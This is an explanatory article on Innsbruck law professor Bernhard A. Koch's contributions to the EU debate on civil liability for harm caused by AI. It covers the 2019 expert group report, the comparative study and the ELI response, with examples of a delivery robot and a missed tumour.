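# Bernhard A. Koch on tort liability for artificial intelligence in the EU

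## Bernhard A. Koch and the liability rules that AI meets in Europe

Bernhard A. Koch, a professor of civil law at the University of Innsbruck, has helped shape the European Union's debate on who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or damages their property. The debate concerns tort law, the rules on when a person must compensate another for harm outside a contract. For example, a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot has no contract with the robot's owner or manufacturer, and so depends on tort law for compensation. These rules are mostly national in the EU, so the same accident can lead to full compensation in one country and none in another.

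Koch has held his Innsbruck chair since 2003. Much of his work concerns strict liability, which makes people liable for harm from a risk they control or a product they make, without proof that they were careless. His publication list on the University of Innsbruck's *Bernhard A. Koch* page goes back to *Die Sachhaftung* ("liability for things"), a book from 1992, the year of his doctorate, that proposed redrawing the boundaries of strict liability. In 2002 he and Helmut Koziol edited a comparative volume on the same subject for the Principles of European Tort Law. The European Group on Tort Law, made up of scholars, published those principles in 2005, with two chapters and one further article by Koch. He now leads the group and its revision of the principles, according to *Bernhard A. Koch*, a profile by the Austrian education agency OeAD. He sat on the European Commission's expert group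 on liability from 2018 to 2020. Since 2021 he has been a Council member of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body in Vienna that advises on European law-making.

### Three joint documents

Koch has written several pieces on AI by himself, including the article "Liability for Emerging Digital Technologies" (2020) and the chapter "The Grey Zone Between Fault and Strict Liability" (2023). He co-wrote the texts closest to EU law-making, however.

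The earliest is the 2019 report, in full the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The Commission set up the group in March 2018 in two formations, one for the 1985 Product Liability Directive and one for new technologies. Koch belonged to the New Technologies Formation, which the Commission asked whether existing liability rules still suited AI, advanced robotics and connected devices, and what to change if they did not. Its members met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and examined six fields of use, including autonomous cars, smart homes, drones and algorithmic decisions in finance. CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU* lists the fifteen members behind the report, and none of its 34 findings is Koch's alone. Another member of the group, writing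 for the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022), described the report as a basis for further EU activity, but added that the Commission's own report of 2020 still left almost every approach open.

In spring 2020 the Commission's Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers commissioned the comparative study. Koch and Ernst Karner, a fellow member of the expert group, wrote the part on Europe, and Mark Geistfeld of New York wrote the part on the United States. They finished it that November (Geistfeld, Karner and Koch, 2023). The text went online in 2021 and came out as a book, *Comparative Law Study on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023.

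The third document, *Response of the European Law Institute* (Koch, Borghetti and colleagues, 2022), responded to the Commission's public consultation on both the reform of the 1985 Product Liability Directive and the need for separate liability rules on AI. Two of Koch's six co-authors, Christiane Wendehorst and Piotr Machnikowski, had also sat with him in the New Technologies Formation, so the response shares three authors with the 2019 report. The other four were Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, Christian Twigg-Flesner, Pascal Pichonnaz and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell.

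### Fault, strict liability and product liability

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) gives the example of an ordinary traffic accident in which the victim may have three claims at once: against the driver for careless driving, against the vehicle's owner under a strict liability rule, and against the producer if the vehicle had a defect.

The claim against the driver falls under fault liability, which applies when someone acted intentionally or with less care than the law requires. The victim normally has to prove the damage, the fault, and the causal link between the two. Victims can bring such a claim against anybody, including a private user, a software company or a hacker, for any harm that national law protects against. The drawback for victims is that the claim fails unless somebody did something wrong, and they have to find out who it was and what they did.

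A victim suing the owner need not show misconduct, only that the risk for which the owner is liable led to harm. For cars, many statutes require only that the vehicle was "in operation" or involved in the accident. The European Commission, citing the comparative study, explained that this liability is usually justified because the liable person benefits from exposing the public to the risk. Legislators introduced such rules for railways, motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear plants, mostly from the nineteenth century onwards, and often capped the compensation in exchange.

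Product liability is strict as well, but it depends on a defect, which means that the product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the victim must prove the defect and its causal link to the damage, but not that the producer was careless. The directive covers death, personal injury and damage to consumer property. Only natural persons can rely on it, so a company whose robot damages the company's warehouse stock must claim under national law.

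Of the three grounds, the EU had harmonised only product liability when Koch and his co-authors wrote, though a few narrower EU rules cover compensation for breaches of data protection and competition law. The expert group found even the harmonisation of product liability incomplete, because the Member States could not agree whether the directive's 500-euro threshold for property damage was a minimum loss, above which the victim recovers everything, or a deductible. The Member States also kept their own paths to compensation alongside the directive.

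### Seven features and three kinds of bad outcome

The expert group concluded that national liability regimes ensure at least basic protection for victims of new technologies, and that European liability law has withstood many disruptive developments before. In its first finding, however, the group listed seven features of digital technology that make the existing rules harder to apply.

Complexity makes the cause of an accident hard to find. An autonomous vehicle exchanges data with other vehicles, road infrastructure and cloud services, and any of these may be the source of an accident. Opacity makes the search harder still, since experts can often test what a self-trained algorithm does without understanding why. The group compared two reasons a smoke detector might fail to sound. An inspection may reveal bad wiring, but to find a firmware error, someone has to analyse the code and how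 it works with the hardware. Openness means that the product needs updates and outside data after its sale, so it is never quite finished. Autonomy and limited predictability go together, because a system that alters its own algorithms as it processes new data may react in ways that nobody programmed. The group added data-drivenness, since a faulty sensor or a missing data feed can cause harm even when the code is sound, and vulnerability, since attackers can get in through the channels used for updates.

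Most of these features existed to some degree before AI. According to the second finding, each change may be gradual, but the disruption comes from the scale of the changes, the number of situations they affect and their combined effect.

The third finding describes three problems that can result. One is that the loss may fall on a person badly placed to bear it. With a traditional car, the owner decided when, where and how to drive and was in charge of repairs, so it made sense to hold the owner liable. The owner of an autonomous car still chooses the destination, but the producer's algorithms determine the route and speed, and the producer maintains the system. The producer may then be the better person to sue, because whoever controls a risk can usually avoid it most cheaply.

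Another problem is incoherence. Suppose a hospital uses an AI-based surgical robot, its staff take every possible care, and the robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. If a human surgeon had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have been liable under national rules of vicarious liability, which make a principal, such as an employer, liable for harm done by a helper. Leaving the patient uncompensated because the helper was a machine would treat two equivalent situations differently. The group used the term functional equivalence for the idea that such situations should be treated alike. This idea supports protecting victims of AI only up to the level that other victims already enjoy.

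Finally, a victim may have a good legal claim but no practical way to pursue it. Tracing how an AI system turned its inputs into a harmful output can take expensive expert work. A victim who wins may recover the cost, but has to decide whether to sue before knowing how likely they are to win.

In its fourth finding, the group concluded that no single liability regime could cover all AI systems, because a drone over a crowd and a trading algorithm pose such different risks. It wanted similar regimes for comparable risks, ideally with existing differences between those regimes removed. It also wanted fault liability, strict liability for risks and strict liability for defective products to continue side by side. Where they overlap, the person who pays first can pass the loss on. For example, the operator of an autonomous vehicle, or the operator's insurer, may compensate the victim and then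 recover some or all of the money from the producer if the car was defective. The seventh finding was that tort law is not the only source of compensation. Contract law protects some victims, and in healthcare other compensation systems may protect others, which leaves a smaller gap for a reform of tort law to fill.

All of this is a forecast based on legal rules and hypothetical cases. In September 2022 the European Commission still knew of no court decision in which these problems had arisen. It said this was because most AI systems with the features that cause them had not yet reached the market.

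### What differs from country to country

The comparative study was meant to test the forecast against existing law. Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues (2023), who reprint it in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Software*, say it aimed to find out whether and how far national tort laws differ on damage caused by AI, and where they may leave injured people unprotected. Karner and Koch limited the study to key issues and selected jurisdictions. They left out the national laws implementing the 1985 Product Liability Directive and applied the rest of tort law to three use cases: autonomous vehicles, autonomous lawnmowers and combine harvesters, and drones.

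One of the differences they took up is the standard of proof, the degree to which a party must persuade the court. The expert group had noted that most civil law systems, the family that includes Germany and France, traditionally require near certainty or at least a high degree of probability, while common law countries require only a probability above 50%. If the evidence made it 70% likely that faulty software caused an injury, a common law court would treat causation as proved and award full compensation, provided the other conditions of liability were met. A court that insisted on near certainty would award nothing. Because AI systems tend to leave doubt about causes, this difference could decide many cases, although courts in several countries soften it by accepting typical sequences of events as provisional proof.

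Countries also differ on who must prove fault. In most, the victim must, but in a few the court presumes fault once the victim has proved the damage and its cause; the expert group named Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia.

National rules differ most on strict liability. Karner and Koch sorted the national systems into those with individual strict liability rules for particular dangers, those with a general clause, and those with strict liability for things. The 2019 report assigns countries to these types. Croatia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Italy and several others have a general rule for dangerous activities or objects, though their courts interpret such rules quite differently. France and Belgium go further and attach liability to the keeping of a thing. Elsewhere the legislature lists specific dangers, and only Austrian courts may extend such rules by analogy to a danger the statute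 does not mention. Strict liability for operating a computer or software was almost unknown in Europe; a rare example is an Austrian provision on certain court computer systems. Whether an AI system falls under strict liability has therefore depended mostly on the machine that contains it.

In their use case on the harvester, Karner and Koch examined motor vehicle liability, liability for things and general risk-based liability in turn. For drones, they found that some countries have a specific strict liability rule, while others may stretch their rules on aircraft, means of transport or dangerous activities to cover them. In other countries no specific regime applies, and anyone injured by a drone has to rely on fault or on a defect in the product.

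Some gaps concern the type of loss. Every legal system compensates bodily injury and damage to physical property, but many restrict claims for purely financial loss, such as money lost through a self-learning algorithm on a financial market. Compensation for destroyed data is also doubtful. German law defines a "thing" as something corporeal, whereas Austrian law has no such limit.

### One car in Germany and in Malta

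The differences are easiest to see in road traffic. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The owner, sitting in the back, has installed every update, and nobody can tell why the car failed to brake. The countries come from the expert group's survey of traffic law.

In Germany, section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of the vehicle, normally its owner, strictly liable. The legislature deliberately kept this rule when it adapted the act to automated vehicles. An injured pedestrian has to show that the car's operation caused the injury, but need not explain what its software did. The keeper's liability insurer pays and, if it suspects a defect, pursues the producer itself. Austria's statute on road and railway accidents similarly makes the vehicle owner liable, as the University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures* notes.

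Malta relies on fault for traffic accidents. If a human driver had hit the pedestrian, a court could judge the driver's speed and attention. Here the owner chose a destination and did nothing careless. The pedestrian can sue the producer, but must then prove either negligence in the design or a defect under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, and the accident may not stem from any flaw in the self-learning system's original design. Compulsory motor insurance does not solve this problem, because the EU has harmonised insurance cover for liability but not liability itself, so the pedestrian may get no compensation. The expert group wrote more cautiously that the suitability of such fault-based regimes for autonomous vehicles "may be disputed".

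Other Member States mix these two approaches. Italy's traffic liability regime depends on the involvement of a driver, so it is unclear how it would apply to a car without one. Spain keeps property damage under fault liability, so different rules would apply to the pedestrian's broken leg and broken laptop. Passengers can fare worse than pedestrians. Greece and the Netherlands exclude them from strict traffic liability, although Dutch motor insurers have agreed since April 2017 to compensate them anyway. The United Kingdom, still a Member State at the time, had passed a statute in 2018 that makes the insurer of an automated vehicle directly liable, which avoids the search for a liable driver.

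The German solution works only because the machine is a motor vehicle. *Product Liability in the Age of AI* points out that a person injured by an autonomous machine on a construction site, where no special liability regime applies, could be left without compensation.

### Why should victims of AI be better off?

In the 2022 ELI response, Koch and colleagues argued that before giving victims of AI a claim as good as the German pedestrian's, the EU should take stock of what victims can already obtain under national law, because this determines whether they will use a new claim at all. The response recalled that in the first decades after 1985, victims in most Member States largely ignored the Product Liability Directive because they had other routes to compensation.

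They also demanded that any rule helping claimants only where a particular technology caused the harm be justified "with an eye to equal treatment of tort law victims in general". They asked why people harmed by a self-driving car should find it easier to collect compensation than those injured by a traditional one. In the Maltese example, strict liability for self-driving cars alone would give the pedestrian a secure claim, while a neighbour with the same injuries from an ordinary car would still have to prove the driver's fault. The usual argument for strict liability, that some activities are especially dangerous, is hard to apply here because people commonly expect automation to reduce accidents. Koch and his co-authors similarly called easier compensation claims counter-intuitive for a technology associated with lower risk.

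They accepted that there might be good reasons for special treatment, and insisted only that whoever designs a liability regime for autonomous vehicles must explain them. They also suspected that special rules for AI might matter less to the injured person than to whoever has already compensated that person, such as a vehicle's keeper who wants to recover the money from the producer.

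## Strict liability for those who operate risky AI systems

Any rule of strict liability must specify how dangerous an activity has to be before someone is liable for harm that due care would not have prevented. The 2005 Principles of European Tort Law, a non-binding model, contain a general test for this. The European Group on Tort Law adopted the test's wording jointly, but Werro and Büyüksagis, in *The bounds between negligence and strict liability*, credit Koch with the chapter on strict liability in the accompanying commentary.

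Under Article 5:101, anyone whose activity is "abnormally dangerous" must pay for the harm typical of that danger, even without fault. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of damage" even when people take all due care, and it must not be a matter of common usage. A risk can be significant because harm is likely or because it would be serious. Blasting rock near houses is a plausible example. Driving is too common to qualify, so strict liability for cars depends on national traffic law.

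Van Boom (2008), in *European Tort Law*, describes this text as the result of a debate among scholars with widely differing outlooks. The rule is narrow, and according to the economic analysis *The Principles of European Tort Law*, it is one of the provisions that fall short of the Principles' own goal of preventing harm.

AI fits the test badly. A robot that travels along a pavement hardly creates a highly significant risk if its operator is careful. The rule would stop covering even a more dangerous machine once it became common, even though it would injure people just as badly. However, the Principles let national legislators add strict liability for dangerous activities that are not abnormally dangerous.

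### Weight, speed and public space

The 2019 report set a different threshold, with no exception for common usage. In its ninth finding, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered strict liability appropriate for technologies that, for example, operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. How significant the harm is depends on its likely frequency and severity combined. Following its principle that comparable risks should have similar liability regimes, the group wanted strict liability for new machines about as dangerous as those already subject to it. It did not accept novelty alone as a reason for strict liability.

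For the time being, the group mainly had in mind machines that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones. It also included objects of a certain minimum weight and speed, such as AI-driven delivery and cleaning robots, if they work where they may endanger others. Smart home appliances would typically not qualify. Stationary surgical or industrial robots might not either, because they endanger only a few people, whom contract law or workers' compensation already protects. By contrast, if a transport robot's sensors fail and it leaves its factory and hits someone on the street, the group thought the factory should compensate that person without proof of fault, even if the rules on motor vehicles do not apply.

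Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, called this test circular because the report does not specify when harm is severe or frequent enough. A business might learn only in court, after an accident, that it was strictly liable. A legislature could prevent this by listing the technologies covered, but then the general test would be superfluous. They added that new technologies often lack the accident data needed to measure their risk.

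They also objected to the emphasis on place and movement. A smart home system can burn down a house and kill the guests, and trading or diagnostic software can cause severe harm without moving. If movement triggers strict liability, a factory may prefer fixed robots to mobile ones just to avoid it.

The circularity objection is serious if courts are to apply the ninth finding directly, but less so if the finding is advice to a legislature, which would have to write definitions anyway. The example of the guests is harder to answer. The group left out stationary robots partly because other rules protect the few people near them, but a guest may have no contract with anyone responsible for the system.

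### Who controls the risk, and who benefits?

The group discussed at length whether strict liability should fall on a machine's producer or on its owner or user. Automation gives the producer more control, but the owner still decides on the machine's use and benefits directly from it. Owners would also still bear the cost if the producer were liable, since the producer would add its insurance premiums to the price.

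Under the tenth finding, the operator is liable, as the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. Control may mean switching a machine on, entering a destination or, in more autonomous systems, shaping the algorithms through continuous updates.

Often two people fit this description. The frontend operator decides on the system's use and benefits from it. The backend operator keeps defining the system's features and provides essential support, and may profit from the data, usage fees or a one-off price that reflects years of expected service. Christiane Wendehorst, not Koch, introduced these two terms into the group's work.

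According to the eleventh finding, strict liability should fall on whichever operator, frontend or backend, has more control over the risk. The group did not use benefit to choose between them because benefit is so hard to quantify. It expected the frontend operator to have more control very often, but less often as technologies come to depend on central services. Ideally, the legislature would decide in advance who is liable. For driverless cars, for instance, it could name the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

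Some traffic laws include defences that excuse the liable person if the accident was unavoidable, or that depend on there being a driver. These defences make little sense when the person in the car is effectively a passenger, so in its twelfth finding the group wanted legislators to reconsider them.

### A delivery robot hits a passer-by

Suppose a shop sends a 40-kilogram robot along the pavement with a customer's order. A software company's servers plan its route, detect obstacles and control its braking. The robot fails to stop and breaks a passer-by's leg.

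The robot probably meets the group's test, since it moves among strangers and is heavy enough to injure them, although the report gives no figures for weight or speed. The shop is the frontend operator because it decides which orders the robot carries and saves the cost of a courier. The software company is the backend operator and earns a fee on each delivery. Because its servers control the brakes, it has more control over this risk and would be strictly liable. If the shop's staff steered the robot remotely and the company only supplied new maps once a month, the shop would be liable instead.

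The passer-by has to prove that the robot hit her and broke her leg, but not why it failed to brake. The software company can then try to recover money from others who contributed to the accident, such as the manufacturer of a faulty brake. The passer-by also keeps any claim she has based on fault, for example against the shop if its staff ignored earlier near misses.

The passer-by cannot see how the shop and the software company have divided control between them, so she may sue the wrong one. Bertolini and Episcopo made a similar objection. Operator liability adds defendants to the producer, who remains liable for defects, without settling how the two regimes fit together. Litigation then becomes more expensive, and victims may end up suing the weakest party, such as a vehicle's owner. They wanted a single party whom every victim could sue first. If the legislature designated the operator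 in advance, as the group preferred, the passer-by would know whom to sue, but the law would still need a rule on how the operator's liability relates to the producer's.

Wendehorst has proposed treating existing and new types of machine differently. Where national law already makes the owner of a car or large drone strictly liable, adding AI should not change the victim's position, though lawmakers may shift liability to the backend operator as automation increases. For new types of machine, she would hold the backend operator or the producer liable, but never a consumer, because consumers cannot be expected to follow changing lists of risky products and adjust their insurance. In the robot case, the software company or the producer would therefore pay, however much control the shop has. Wendehorst also doubted that a separate regime was worth the effort, since a small change to product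 liability might achieve as much.

### When the operator cannot pay

The passer-by's claim is worth little if the software company is insolvent. The 33rd finding therefore concerns compulsory liability insurance, which becomes more suitable as the potential harm grows more frequent or severe and as the operator becomes less likely to be able to compensate victims alone. The premium also makes the operator pay for the risk in advance.

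The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies did not want strict liability to carry compulsory insurance automatically. Some operators can pay from their own funds. Insurers may also refuse to cover a new technology because they lack the experience to calculate its risk, and a duty to insure would then keep it off the market. The group suggested that caps on liability or other forms of financial security might help. For risks similar to those of road traffic, it thought victims might also need a direct claim against the insurer.

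The group gave compensation funds a smaller role. Under the 34th finding, they may help victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect on it. Where insurance is compulsory, the group advised setting up a fund for harm from uninsured or unidentified machines, modelled on the EU's motor insurance rules. If an unknown hacker had sent the robot into the passer-by, a scheme like those for victims of violent crime might compensate her for serious injuries.

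Bertolini and Episcopo wanted to use funds much more widely, including in place of insurance where the market is too small or the risk too uncertain. Taxes could finance such a fund, for example for technologies that serve people with disabilities. A tax-financed fund would compensate victims reliably, but it would relieve operators of a cost that the 2019 report assigns to them because they control the technology and benefit from it. Bertolini and Episcopo also mentioned private financing, which could avoid this problem if operators paid according to their risk.

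### The Parliament's draft regulation of 2020

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for legislation in a resolution that included a complete draft regulation. The draft kept the distinction between frontend and backend operators but left courts less to decide. An annex would list every high-risk system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months.

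| | The 2019 report | The Parliament's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability applies to | Technologies that may typically cause significant harm, for example in non-private environments | AI systems on the high-risk list |
| Who is liable | The operator with more control | All operators, jointly |
| Other systems | Fault liability, with the burden of proof reversed only in some cases | Fault liability, with fault always presumed |
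| Caps | To match strict liability for comparable risks | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for property damage or certain immaterial harm |
| Insurance | Compulsory only where a careful analysis shows a need | Compulsory for all high-risk systems |

The passer-by would do better in some respects under the Parliament's draft. If delivery robots were on its list, she could claim the full amount from either the shop or the software company, and the two would have to settle their shares between themselves. But the draft excluded backend operators already covered by the 1985 Product Liability Directive, so there could still be disputes about which regime applied.

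If delivery robots were not on the list, she would rely on presumed fault. The operator could escape liability by proving that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge despite reasonable precautions, or that the operator had chosen, started, monitored and updated the system with due diligence. Because this rule was not limited to businesses, it would also have applied to the owner of a smart lawnmower. Wendehorst criticised the rule for burdening consumers with risks they had hardly ever borne under national law.

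Even under strict liability, the draft covered "significant immaterial harm" that results in a verifiable economic loss, as well as physical harm. Wendehorst pointed out that if recruitment software on the high-risk list advised against a candidate for sound reasons and without discrimination, the candidate could still claim the lost income, because strict liability requires only that the system caused the harm. She concluded that strict liability should cover only physical harm, in which she included damage to data and recognised psychological illness.

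### High-risk does not mean dangerous

By the time of the 2022 ELI response, the Commission had given the term "high-risk" a second use in its proposed AI Act, a law on the safety of AI systems that attaches special duties to systems in a high-risk category. Using the same category for strict liability would have been convenient.

Koch and colleagues advised against strict liability for operators of risky AI systems. They explained that strict liability usually applies to things or conduct that create a specific risk for society, whereas AI is often not inherently dangerous, because its risk depends on where and how widely people use it. A system would likely not qualify as inherently dangerous just because the AI Act classifies it as high-risk. They could imagine strict liability for particular systems whose mere use is dangerous. For other systems, they considered presuming a breach of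 duty, so that the victim would not have to prove fault but the defendant could disprove it.

Recruitment software illustrates the difference. The draft AI Act classed it as high-risk because it can affect people's careers and their right to equal treatment, but it cannot physically injure anyone as a car can. A car is dangerous whatever software it contains. Koch, writing alone at about this time, likewise thought AI would mainly produce classic tort cases where it controls hardware that can injure people or damage property.

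Koch and his co-authors found that the harm done by biased recruitment software is hard to classify in tort law. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects might claim for the loss of a chance, which only some Member States recognise. The lost salary is purely financial loss, which is hard to recover under some national laws. The applicant might also claim a violation of personality rights, which protect a person's dignity and identity.

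Koch and colleagues strongly advised against solving this problem with hybrid categories such as "immaterial harm that results in a verifiable economic loss", which the Parliament had included. National laws treat non-financial harm and purely financial loss very differently, and a new category for AI alone would distort that distinction. An applicant turned down by biased software might then have a claim that an applicant turned down by a biased manager lacked. They preferred to deal with such cases separately, outside a general tort rule. This protects the coherence of national law, but until someone drafts the separate rules, the applicant's compensation depends on the country.

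### Does the ELI response narrow the 2019 report?

Koch's paper mostly makes the position of the expert group's 2019 report more specific. The group had also rejected a single regime for all AI, kept smart home appliances out of strict liability and left most systems to fault liability. Neither text supports strict liability for a recruitment program. The AI Act's high-risk category did not yet exist in 2019, so the group had no reason to warn against borrowing it.

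The response is nevertheless more cautiously worded on strict liability than the 2019 report. The report says that technologies comparable to existing strict liability risks "should" be subject to it, and names delivery robots. The response says only that strict liability "might be envisaged" where mere use is inherently dangerous. A delivery robot on a crowded pavement may satisfy both tests, but a slow, light one could pass the first and fail the second. Under the response, the operator could then defeat a passer-by's claim by proving sufficient care, which would be no defence under the report. Since both texts have several authors, the change cannot simply be attributed to Koch.

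Koch discussed the boundary in a chapter he wrote alone, "The Grey Zone Between Fault and Strict Liability and Where to Place AI", in the conference volume *Liability for AI* (2023). He grouped the arguments by their focus: the damage, causation, the activity causing harm, the defendant's interests, loss adjustment and public policy. This made the danger of an activity, on which the 2005 test depends, one consideration among several.

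The Principles also support the idea of a grey zone. Article 4:201 allows the burden of proving fault to be reversed, and Steininger (2023), in *Art 4:201 PETL*, explains that the European Group on Tort Law intended it for cases between fault and strict liability. The delivery robot may be such a case if it is too dangerous for ordinary fault liability but not dangerous enough for Article 5:101.

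### Back to the national legislatures

The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 would only have made fault claims easier to prove and did not take up strict liability for operators. In July 2025, while the Commission was considering whether to withdraw the proposal, the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs received a study that called for a return to strict liability, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025). The study compared four options: withdrawing the proposal, keeping it as it was, adding a specific fault rule for high-risk AI, or turning it into a strict liability regime for high-risk AI.

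Bertolini judged strict liability best and the specific fault rule second best. Under strict liability, a single operator, who controls the system and benefits economically from it, would compensate the victim and spread the cost through insurance and prices. Victims would then hardly need rules on disclosure and presumptions. Without a common regime, he expected national laws to diverge, and cited Germany's legislation on automated driving and a draft AI law in Italy. He thought keeping the proposal unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because it would create similar problems and also obstruct better legislation later.

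In 2021 Bertolini criticised the line between high and low risk as uncertain, and a fixed statutory list removes much of that uncertainty. It does not address the point that Koch and his co-authors made in 2022. If the list comes from the AI Act, strict liability will cover systems listed because they threaten fundamental rights, and a separate rule on compensable harm will have to limit the resulting claims.

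The Commission withdrew its proposal, which left strict liability for operators to the Member States. In Austria, Koch wrote the expert opinion for the civil law section of the 2025 national jurists' conference in Innsbruck. The University of Innsbruck lists it as *Zukunftsfähiges österreichisches Haftungsrecht* ("Austrian liability law fit for the future"), so it concerns Austrian liability law in general, not AI alone. According to the conference programme (Österreichischer Juristentag, 2025), a first draft reform of Austria's law of damages two decades earlier had led to years of debate but no result, and the Commission's two proposals of 2022 gave the section a reason to try again. If no existing statute covers the delivery robot, a passer-by in Innsbruck who wants to hold its operator strictly liable has to persuade a court that the robot is comparable to the dangers for which Austrian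 law already imposes strict liability.

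## Liability for fault and the burden of proof

The 2019 report and the 2022 ELI response would reserve strict liability for a limited range of dangerous systems, so most people harmed by AI would still have to base their claims on someone's fault. A court must then decide what care the law required of the people behind the system, and one of the parties must prove that they did or did not take it.

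The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies compared AI systems with ordinary tools to explain why fault is hard to prove when AI causes harm. A person who uses a tool can be at fault for undertaking the task at all, using a tool to do it, choosing the wrong tool, or handling or supervising it badly. Courts can usually judge these decisions because it is clear how a ladder or a drill should work. In 2019 there were no well-established models of how an AI system should work. Where no statute defined the standard of care, victims had to convince the court of what it was before they could prove a breach.

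The group warned that when a self-learning system makes a harmful choice nobody programmed, its autonomy may also seem to break the causal link between human conduct and the damage. The victim could still argue that someone was careless in marketing the system or in using it where the harm occurred.

### Should the machine itself be liable?

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an "electronic personality" for robots, which would let victims sue the machine. The group's eighth finding was that tort law does not need this, because people or companies can generally be held responsible for the harm that even fully autonomous systems cause.

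The group's main objection to legal personality for AI was that a defendant needs assets. If a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents, somebody would have to pay its insurance premiums or give it a fund. Victims would pursue the person who benefits from the car if the fund were too small, and would be no better off than under existing law if it were sufficient, which would make the car's legal personality a formality. Any fixed fund would also cap liability. Citing a 2019 chapter that Koch wrote alone, the group predicted attempts at "piercing the electronic veil", as creditors sometimes try to reach the owners behind a company. The 2022 ELI response also considered legal personality unnecessary for tort law.

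### A tumour that the software missed

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to screen lung scans. The system sends suspicious scans to a radiologist and files the rest as clear, including one patient's. Nine months later, a doctor finds an advanced tumour that was already visible on the old scan. The hospital kept no logs, so nobody can tell which software version was running or whether the system had warned of a blurred image.

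The patient sues the hospital in tort. He normally bears the burden of proof, so he loses if a necessary fact remains unproven. He must show that the hospital negligently breached a duty of care, that this breach led to the wrong result, and that the wrong result harmed him because earlier treatment would have helped. The old scan proves only that the system missed the tumour. Even a carefully chosen and maintained system can miss a tumour, so he will probably lose.

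The sixteenth finding would at least help him identify what the hospital might have done wrong. Under it, operators have duties to choose a system that suits the task and their own skills, to monitor it and to maintain it. The hospital might have to test the system on its own scanners, have radiologists check a sample of the scans filed as clear, and install updates. The group wanted producers to design and describe their products so that operators can meet these duties. It also observed that courts in many countries have raised duties of care so far that fault liability is hard to distinguish from strict liability. He would still need evidence that the hospital had breached one of its duties.

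### Treating the system like a human helper

The eighteenth finding turns the idea of functional equivalence into a rule that an operator should be liable for an autonomous system to the same extent as for a human helper doing the same work. The patient could then succeed without proving that the hospital's managers or staff were careless.

Vicarious liability usually requires the helper to have done something wrong, so courts need a standard for judging a machine. The group discussed this at length without reaching a final conclusion. In its nineteenth finding, it preferred to apply the human standard until the technology outperforms humans at preventing harm. Under this approach, courts should then compare the machine with similar technology that the operator could be expected to use.

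The group illustrated this with a surgical robot. If the robot's cut is twice as long as a human surgeon's would have been, misconduct is easy to establish. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the court has to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about a better X-ray machine. If software misses a tumour that an ordinary radiologist would have seen, the patient does not need to explain the software's error. If only a better program would have found the tumour, he has to argue about the hospital's duty to choose a suitable system, so the finding helps him most while machines are no better than people.

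It also helps him more in some countries than in others. In Germany a principal can escape vicarious liability in tort by proving that he selected and supervised the helper carefully. Austrian tort law generally makes principals liable only for helpers who are unfit or whom they know to be dangerous. Koch and colleagues endorsed both findings in 2022 but wanted to leave these national rules intact, so that EU law would not disrupt them more than necessary.

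### Missing logs and broken safety rules

The group wanted to require producers to build in logging where the records would typically be essential for finding out whether a risk of the technology had caused harm. Logging would also have to be proportionate and comply with data protection law and trade secret rules. Self-driving cars would clearly meet these conditions, since accidents are frequent and serious and the extra cost is small, but a talking doll would not, because its logs would have to include recordings of a child's conversations.

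If the logs are missing, or the defendant refuses reasonable access to them, the twenty-second finding creates a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume whatever the logs could have helped the patient to prove, for example that the hospital had ignored a warning about the image, until the hospital disproved it. The hospital can recover the money from the producer if it has to pay only because the producer built no logging function, but not if the hospital switched the function off.

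Under the twenty-fourth finding, breaking a safety rule can reverse the burden of proving causation, fault or a defect if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of damage. Only rules adopted by lawmakers count, not technical standards that develop in practice. The group also considered presuming that a defendant who had followed the rules was not at fault or had not caused the harm. It rejected this because the technology changes faster than the rules, and a company that merely complied might ignore new threats.

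### How far should the burden shift?

The twenty-fifth finding keeps the general rule that victims must prove what caused their harm. The twenty-sixth allows courts to ease this burden after weighing six factors:

- how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm;
- how likely it is that the cause was either the technology or something else within the same sphere;
- whether the technology had a known defect, even if its role in the accident is unclear;
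- how far experts can trace and understand the system's processes afterwards;
- how accessible and comprehensible its data are;
- what kind of harm occurred or could have occurred, and how serious it was.

The idea of a sphere matters when the harm has several possible causes. Suppose an expert thinks it 30% likely that an overdue update caused the miss, 25% likely that staff chose the wrong settings, 10% likely that they took a poor scan, and 35% likely that the cause lay outside the hospital. No single cause reaches 50%, but those within the hospital's sphere add up to 65%. This could justify making the hospital prove that none of them was responsible. The group did not prescribe a particular method, since that might interfere with national procedure.

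Some legal systems instead reduce the compensation in line with the probability, at least in certain cases. In this example, the hospital would pay 65% of the loss. Koch co-edited a comparative volume on this approach, *Proportional Liability* (2013). The group mentioned the approach but did not recommend it in its findings.

Finally, the twenty-seventh finding reverses the burden of proving fault if establishing the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim. The victim must first prove that the technology caused the harm. The table shows how each rule would work on its own in the tumour case.

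| Rule | What the patient must prove | What the hospital can prove in response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault liability | A negligent breach, its link to the missed tumour, and the resulting harm | It need not prove anything |
| System treated as a helper | Performance below the required standard, and the resulting harm | In Germany, careful selection and supervision |
| Missing logs | Whatever the logs would not have shown, including the medical harm | That the facts presumed from the missing logs are untrue |
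| Broken safety rule | The violation, the rule's protective purpose, and the harm | That the violation did not cause the miss, or that it was not at fault |
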